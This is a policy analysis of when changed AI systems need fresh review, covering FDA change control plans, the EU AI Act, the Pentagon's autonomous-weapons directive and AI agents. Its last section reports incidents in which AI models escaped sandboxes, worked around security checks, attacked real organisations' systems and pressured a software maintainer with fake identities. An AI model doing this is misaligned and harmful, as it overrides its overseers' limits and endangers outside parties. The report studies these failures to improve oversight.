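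The FDA has no separate rule for changes in a device's autonomy. The "automatic" changes discussed in its guidance are updates that software makes to the model without a person's involvement. The agency will consider plans for such updates and suggests that companies set boundaries on what the software may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

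The skin-lesion example suggests that removing a clinician requires a new submission. The same would probably apply if the ventilator software adjusted the ventilator itself instead of recommending settings, though the FDA doesn't discuss that case. An explicit rule would be better, because without one a company might describe the change as a more convenient way of delivering the same recommendation.

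Some developers use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers and choose the best version. A judge can share a blind spot with the model it scores, and so approve the errors it was meant to catch. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that companies also get an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects.

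### Fibresolve, a device updated under its plan

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use it alongside other evidence before turning to invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested a second version that IMVARIA developed under its plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

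Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It combines the original neural network with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. If the forced vital capacity is missing, the device uses version 1.

Under the protocol, version 2 had to meet the targets set for the original device. The researchers tested for sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly rules out) above 80 percent. Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, here 10 percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

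| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 patients with the disease | 34 identified (41.0%) | 37 identified (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| 217 patients without it | 188 ruled out (86.6%) | 191 ruled out (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10 points, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. The improvement amounts to three patients in each group.

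The 10-point margin is wide enough that version 2 would still have passed the non-inferiority test if it had identified three fewer patients than version 1 instead of three more. The interval would then have run from about −9.1 to +1.2 points. But version 2 would have identified only 31 of 83 patients, too few to show with the usual confidence that sensitivity is above 30 percent. The fixed target can therefore rule out a decline that the comparison between versions would allow.

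Testing both versions on the same patients makes small differences easier to detect. But those patients' records date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two US centres, so the result provides little evidence about newer scanners or other hospitals. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions identified only 11.8 percent of those with the disease. A company can pass a non-inferiority test without improving on a weakness in the original device.

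IMVARIA could make this update without a new submission because its plan specified it. Under the FDA's general rules, the company would almost certainly need a new submission before Fibresolve could diagnose patients without a doctor. It would probably also need one before the device could be used on children, since the study included only adults, or used to predict how long patients will live. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite research in which a version of the classifier predicted mortality, but predicting mortality is a different use from supporting a diagnosis.

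### How many devices have plans

Few companies use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90 percent of the plans, a protocol for 83 percent, arrangements for notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. The missing parts may be in confidential submissions, which hospitals can't check.

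*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint covering authorisations up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining.

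A third study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. The studies' counts are inconsistent, because the 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for all AI devices over three years. The researchers may have defined a plan or an AI device differently. Inconsistencies in the FDA's records may also explain part of the difference, since the radiology preprint found that the agency's database and the summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34. All three studies still found plans in only a small minority of devices.

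Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect that companies face barriers nobody has identified. One barrier may be that a company has to predict its changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI often can't do this when they apply. Other companies may not intend to make significant changes.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

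The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements, before a company sells high-risk AI. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The definition covers only changes that affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

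Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This is similar to an FDA plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give. The FDA wants the company to link each change to a particular test. On a literal reading, Article 3(23) would even allow a provider to plan a change of purpose, which the FDA would not allow, though the first assessment would presumably have to cover the new purpose as well.

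Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Medical AI must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add predetermined change control plans to that regulation. Until lawmakers adopt it, a company could get a change approved in advance under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under the device regulation.

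The main guidance on how the two laws apply together is MDCG 2025-6, from a group of national authorities that the European Commission chairs. It discusses plans of this kind, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*. The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the concept of substantial modification.

### Does review delay safety improvements?

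The case for advance approval is that patients are worse off while an improvement waits for review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay better surgical software. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost of repeated assessments often leads companies to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

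A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose an update prevents one missed diagnosis per 1,000 patients, and hospitals use the device on 10,000 patients a week. Delaying the update 13 weeks for review would then result in 130 missed diagnoses. But suppose 1 update in 10 makes the device worse by the same amount, and a review would have caught it. On average, skipping the review prevents 117 missed diagnoses per update but causes one extra for every week a bad update would stay in use. Skipping it is therefore better unless companies take more than 117 weeks to notice a bad update. If bad updates do ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 12 weeks.

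The argument for advance approval therefore depends on how quickly someone notices a bad update, which is a weak point in the current system. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, explains that the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance because a decline is not a reportable event. A hospital might report one patient's injury, but an increase from 10 to 11 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients produces no single event to report. Companies may monitor for such declines privately, but the radiology preprint found no sign of such monitoring in public summaries.

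The main objection is that a plan can authorise many small changes whose combined effect nobody has tested. Suppose a device starts with 90 percent sensitivity, and the plan allows each update to be up to 3 percentage points worse than the previous version. If each update loses 2 points, all of them pass, but after five updates sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent. If each update were compared with the original device instead, the second would fail because it is 4 points worse.

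The FDA recommends, but does not require, that companies compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, test the planned changes together, and assess their cumulative effect. The company writes the cumulative assessment before it has made any of the changes. It can't test every combination in advance, because five optional modifications can produce 32 versions of a device and repeated retraining can produce many more.

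When a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale, the statute requires it to compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not one changed later under a plan. Otherwise one company could change its device in small steps and a competitor could use the result as the starting point for further changes. A changed version can become a basis for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. For that submission, the agency asks for a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review again whether each was adequate.

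Under the AI Act, providers must explain in the technical documentation how a system will continue to comply after its planned changes, and must monitor it in use. The Act doesn't explicitly require providers to compare the changed system with the original version or to assess the changes' combined effect, so an assessor would have to ask for both.

Neither regime sets a general limit on how much performance may decline in total. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how companies should measure safety over time, and proposes measures borrowed from finance, including limits on the risk of bad outcomes. The FDA could use a simpler remedy under its existing power to set performance requirements for changes made under a plan. It could approve a plan only on the condition that every version's performance stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

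## Autonomous weapons: when the United States requires a new review

Makers of medical AI can plan their changes in advance partly because their devices, unlike weapons, have no enemy trying to make them fail. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, takes this into account in its rules on when a changed weapon needs a new review.

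The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (operational use). Before development, the officials check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, a legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

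A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. If officials approved a drone for use against "military vehicles in open country", a service can change a good deal before it needs new approval. It can change much less if the approval covers only one type of vehicle in one desert.

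### The five triggers

Suppose officials have approved a drone that circles over open desert, recognises one model of missile launcher with its camera, and dives into it without asking an operator. (The drone and all its figures are invented.)

Engineers might change the drone's algorithms by retraining its recognition software to find launchers half hidden under netting. The drone would find more launchers but might also mistake more lorries for them, because it would need to see less of each vehicle. California lets a robotaxi company retrain its software without a new approval, but US policy on autonomous weapons can require one for a substantial change to the algorithms alone.

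A new mission can put different people near the weapon. Suppose commanders used the drone to clear launchers before an air raid and now want it to guard a convoy. It will fly over friendly vehicles, which its tests may not have included.

A new environment can lead a weapon to make more mistakes even if its software is as accurate as before. Suppose the software mistakes 1 civilian lorry in 10,000 for a launcher. Over the desert, the weapon encounters 10 civilian lorries per flight, so it attacks one by mistake about once in 1,000 flights. Near a town, it might encounter 1,000 per flight and attack one by mistake about once in 10 flights.

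The service might also add a target, such as a rocket vehicle built on the chassis of a common civilian lorry. The drone could then become much more dangerous to lorry drivers, because it might mistake their vehicles for the new target, even if it still recognised the original launcher well.

Finally, the enemy might start covering its launchers with canvas frames so that they look like water tankers. The drone, its mission, the desert and the launchers themselves have not changed, but tests on undisguised launchers no longer show how the drone will perform. The enemy could also make real water tankers look like launchers, hoping that the United States will kill civilians. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a similar concern in a letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026). He warned that US forces could lose access to foreign bases and airspace because of an accident involving allies or civilians,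 which gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such an accident.

### How an adversary uses up evidence

Bad weather can make old tests less relevant, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which a weapon does worst and create more of them.

The discount for a changed mix of conditions, described earlier for robotaxis, shows how much this can weaken the test evidence. Suppose the drone passed 5,000 tests without a failure, and 5 of them involved canvas covers. At 95 percent confidence, the tests support a claim that it fails less than about once in 1,670 encounters. If the enemy then covers half its launchers, the share of covered launchers rises from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, a factor of 500. Dividing the 5,000 tests by that factor leaves the equivalent of 10, which support only a claim that the drone fails less than about once in 4 encounters.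 The drone may handle canvas covers well, but five tests are too few to show it.

The countermeasures trigger is therefore an important addition to the lists in earlier sections. But read literally, the triggers apply only to a modified version or variant of an approved weapon, so a new disguise might not require a senior review if nobody has altered the drone.

Other parts of the directive partly fill this gap. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it and identify when changes in its design or operating environment require more testing. Commanders must also use it in ways consistent with its testing and approval. A new disguise should therefore lead to new tests, but the officials who accepted the earlier tests may never see the results.

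Monitoring may be inconsistent in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

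### Testing a changed weapon

Changes too small for a senior review still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Engineers usually do this with *regression tests*, repeating old tests on the new version to find anything that has stopped working. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the directive, required regression tests by name. The 2023 version calls for the best available methods instead, including simulation where feasible.

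A regression test can show that the drone still breaks off an attack when it loses sight of the target, but not how it will respond to a new disguise, because the old tests didn't include that disguise.

Testers also have to look for new *operating states*. The drone might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. The state transition matrix is a table showing how the weapon can move from one state to another, and with four states it has 16 entries. If engineers add a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground, the table grows to 25 entries. One of the nine new entries might let the drone go from waiting to attacking without tracking the target first. A change to the table may therefore require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

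The 2012 version required tests of each new state, while the 2023 version lets the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decide how much of this testing to require. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

The directive has no explicit rule on weapons that learn in the field, but the general testing rule would presumably apply, because a weapon that adjusts its own software has changed. If the drone updated itself after every flight, testers would have to check it each time, which would make such learning impractical unless the Department had approved the learning process itself.

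The directive requires evidence that people can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data and correct unintended behaviour. This requirement may conflict with the senior review. For example, engineers might retrain the drone within a week to recognise canvas covers, but the new algorithm might differ enough from the old one to need two more approvals.

### What changed in 2023

The 2012 version already required two senior approvals for weapons outside its exempt categories, but it didn't specify when a modified weapon lost its earlier approval. A service that retrained an approved drone could have argued that the approval still covered it. The five triggers were new, although *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the Department's own news service, describes the core of the directive as unchanged. That may be true of the directive's principles.

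The 2023 version also requires the review when a service makes an existing weapon autonomous, unless an exemption applies. If an operator used to choose each launcher and engineers now let the drone choose, the Department would treat the drone as a weapon it had never approved, even if the airframe and warhead were the same.

However, none of the five triggers mentions the operator. Suppose the approved drone attacks by itself, but a supervisor can call off the attack. If commanders reassigned the supervisor, a safeguard would be lost, yet the change might not fit any of the triggers. Whether it was allowed would depend on whether the original approval had specified a supervisor.

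### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

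The defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, but that equipment can have people inside. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on an operator selecting the targets, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. An operator has six minutes for each target if software proposes 10 an hour, but only 18 seconds if it proposes 200. The human check is much weaker at the higher rate, yet the weapon is still semi-autonomous and exempt. The general requirement for appropriate human judgement also applies to these weapons, though Liang points out that it lacks a clear definition.

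The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 waiver expressly kept the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but a separate part of the directive still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules either, so the duty to collect evidence remains even though the senior officials no longer check it. The waiver has no expiry date, and the directive doesn't require anyone to review the weapon once the emergency is over.

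### What is known about its use

In 2019 a spokesperson reportedly said that the Department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Department was still disclosing little in June 2026. So outsiders can't tell how often officials have approved or rejected a weapon, or waived the review.

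The Department may have had few weapons to review. An official said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the Department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same article describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor it. Most of the public dispute has been about large AI models from companies such as Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Department is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

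### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for rigorous testing. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

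Liang reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses, while the House version defers more to the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), negotiators were still working on a compromise in mid-November, and the bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed one.

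### How much discretion is too much?

The main objection to the rule on modified weapons is that the directive doesn't define "substantially". The service that wants the change is the first to judge whether it is substantial. The service can ask a working group of Department officials whether the weapon needs a review, but it doesn't have to. The Department requires a written record when a service decides that a weapon is exempt. The directive doesn't require one when a service decides that a change was not substantial, so an auditor might find nothing to check.

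The Department argues that it needs flexibility because it can't predict which technologies and threats will matter. When it released the 2023 text, it stressed that the directive set requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to the news site Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the revision, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive was written to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any AI policy may be outdated in six months and that the military must be able to respond to its adversaries.

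This argument is stronger for weapons than for taxis because enemies adapt. If an enemy changed its disguises every six weeks and each change required a three-month review, the drone would never have an up-to-date approval, and the enemy could keep it out of use with canvas and paint. But adaptation also makes old evidence go out of date faster, so skipping the review doesn't make the drone any safer to use.

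Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November 2026 policy on weapons that shoot down drones is meant to shorten lengthy approvals. In its announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Department tells services to review a weapon's safety only once for each configuration and use, unless a material change has made it risky in some new way. An enemy's new tactic could be such a change, but a faster review could easily miss it by checking only for changes to the weapon, its configuration and its use.

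The same policy also allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. Such approvals would be a better model for Directive 3000.09's urgent-need waiver, which could expire after, say, 90 days unless officials had reviewed the evidence. For ordinary approvals, officials could list the countermeasures that testers had tried and set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. Engineers could then retrain the drone against a new disguise without a senior review if it stayed below that rate in fresh tests against the old disguises and the new one.

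## AI agents: new permissions, network access and longer tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. An administrator can give an agent new permissions in a minute by changing a setting, whereas engineers need time to retrain a drone. In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted outside their intended limits. All of these agents were being tested or used internally, often with fewer safeguards than a public product has.

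### The limits around an agent

Suppose a company approves an agent to find bugs in its code. The table shows seven parts of the agent's safety boundary and how each might change.

| Part of the boundary | Approved setting | Possible change | What the old tests no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read files and run tests | Delete files | That engineers can undo a mistake |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | A key to one set of code | A key to the customer database | That mistakes affect only the code |
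| Network access | None | The open internet | That mistakes affect only the company |
| Running time | 30 minutes | Three days | How the agent behaves after the first half hour |
| Human approvals | An engineer approves every edit | The agent makes small edits by itself | That someone would notice a bad edit |
| Monitors | Software checks each action as it happens | Staff read the logs once a day | That someone could stop the agent in time |
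| Refusal safeguards | Training to decline harmful requests, and a classifier that blocks them | Classifier off for a security test | That the agent won't carry out an attack |

A classifier here is a separate program that looks for dangerous requests or outputs. Of everything in the table, only the training to decline harmful requests is part of the model. The company can change the rest without changing the model.

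Permissions can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can both read confidential contracts and email outsiders can leak the contracts, either by mistake or because someone tricks it. It couldn't do so with only one of those permissions. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, so a reviewer who looks only at the newest permission will miss most of the combinations.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied loss of control risk at an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the company on public documents. One hazard they identified is that the safeguards don't match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. They also found that reviewers of the agent's code check individual changes but not their cumulative effect on the company's security rules.

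Slow monitoring is another weakness. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute would complete 300 before anyone saw the first.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI says such models may act for "hours, days, or even weeks" without a person directing them, but doesn't give a measured task length.

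OpenAI began with limited, monitored use of the new model inside the company. Its earlier models ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. When they met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, whereas the new model often kept trying.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted the results.

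OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The harm was small, but nobody had approved the model's action or could fully reverse it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers from the servers that ran an evaluation. After a security check blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the check. It openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard that checks actions one at a time can miss what a sequence of actions is leading to.

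#### Why the earlier tests missed it

OpenAI says its existing evaluations had not captured these failures, but it does not name those evaluations. It suggests tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does. In the contest, for example, the model needed an hour to find the weakness, so a 30-minute test would have shown it staying in the sandbox.

A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to take a serious unsanctioned action. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 in any one hour, the chance of at least one during a 100-hour task is 9.5 percent. This assumes that every hour is equally risky, which may be optimistic. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so the later hours, which short tests don't cover, could be the most dangerous.

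The model was new, and it was also allowed to run for longer. Earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, so OpenAI's account doesn't show that longer running time alone would make an older model dangerous.

#### The evidence for restoring access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. Before restoring access, it made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
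- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the model and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

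This evidence is useful, but it mostly concerns failures OpenAI already knew about. Repeating old incidents doesn't show how the safeguards will handle new ones. OpenAI also warns that the model may not attempt the same action each time, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. It doesn't report the number of situations or the share of actions the safeguards caught.

The judgement of low severity is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. A reviewer would call this minor based only on the result, but might not if they rated what the command could have done.

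The several weeks without a serious incident would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said how many tasks the model completed. By the formula used earlier for driving scenarios, about 300 tasks without a serious incident would support a claim that the rate is below 1 per 100 tasks, provided the tasks were typical and the monitor detected every incident.

The new monitor also relies on the user to decide whether an alert is a false alarm and the model may continue. Users who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them by reflex, as the train drivers did with their warning buzzer. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

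### Anthropic's evaluations: a false assumption about isolation

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then looked for similar cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

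The runs were security exercises in which a model has to break into a computer on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

Nobody had decided to widen the boundary. The approved setting was "no internet", and an auditor reading the instructions would have found nothing wrong. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't identify any of the incidents until late July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed them either.

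The false assumption that removed the network barrier also undermined other safeguards. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public products to measure everything the models could do. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained, which this one was not. The models' safety training was still in place, but it offered much less protection because a model that has been told it is in a simulation may treat a real company as part of the exercise.

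The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
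- **An internal research model** stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, although it had already broken in.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging, but the company cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That seems a fair account of how the incidents began, since none could have happened in a properly isolated environment. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal.

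Isolation is also easier to verify than a model's judgement. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic agrees that carefully checking internet access before the evaluations and monitoring them live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection. If only 600 did, for example, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

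### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and, to measure the models' full abilities, had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with attacks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

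AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
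| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

These percentages don't measure how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use. Public versions have their classifiers on, and most users don't ask an agent to break into a network. Some of AISI's instructions also contained an error that made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

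The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The 10 runs are therefore weaker evidence than 10 separate failures, and comparing the models by these percentages could be misleading. Even if the 44 clean runs were independent, they wouldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 6.6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

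The rate of such serious misbehavior is probably much lower in ordinary use than in AISI's tests, but the number of tasks is much larger. If agents performed 10 million tasks a day and misbehaved this seriously in 1 in a million, there would be 10 incidents a day. Office agents may also hold credentials that AISI's agents lacked, such as access to a payroll system, so they could cause kinds of harm that AISI's runs didn't show. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

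Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had internet access and no classifiers. AISI had judged that risk acceptable and admits it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI put new models into an unchanged environment, the reverse of the Ariane 5 failure, in which engineers had reused Ariane 4 software on a new rocket. An approval for internet access should therefore apply to a particular model and expire when a more capable one replaces it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

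### What triggers a new assessment

Each company sets its own rules for when to reassess its most capable, or "frontier", models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that three companies' policies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. That schedule is tied to stages in a model's development and use, so it can miss a new permission granted between evaluations.

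Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) sets thresholds for "capability or usage". One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside major AI companies. A model whose abilities stayed the same could cross this threshold if staff gave it more access. The threshold doesn't define how much access counts as extensive, so Anthropic has to judge.

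The policy requires Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. A May 2026 revision refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports, according to Anthropic's change log. The original policy went further in one respect, as it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

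OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. It can also apply to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. A major new permission could be such a change. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to internal use but criticized the sections on safeguards for not addressing the level of assurance.

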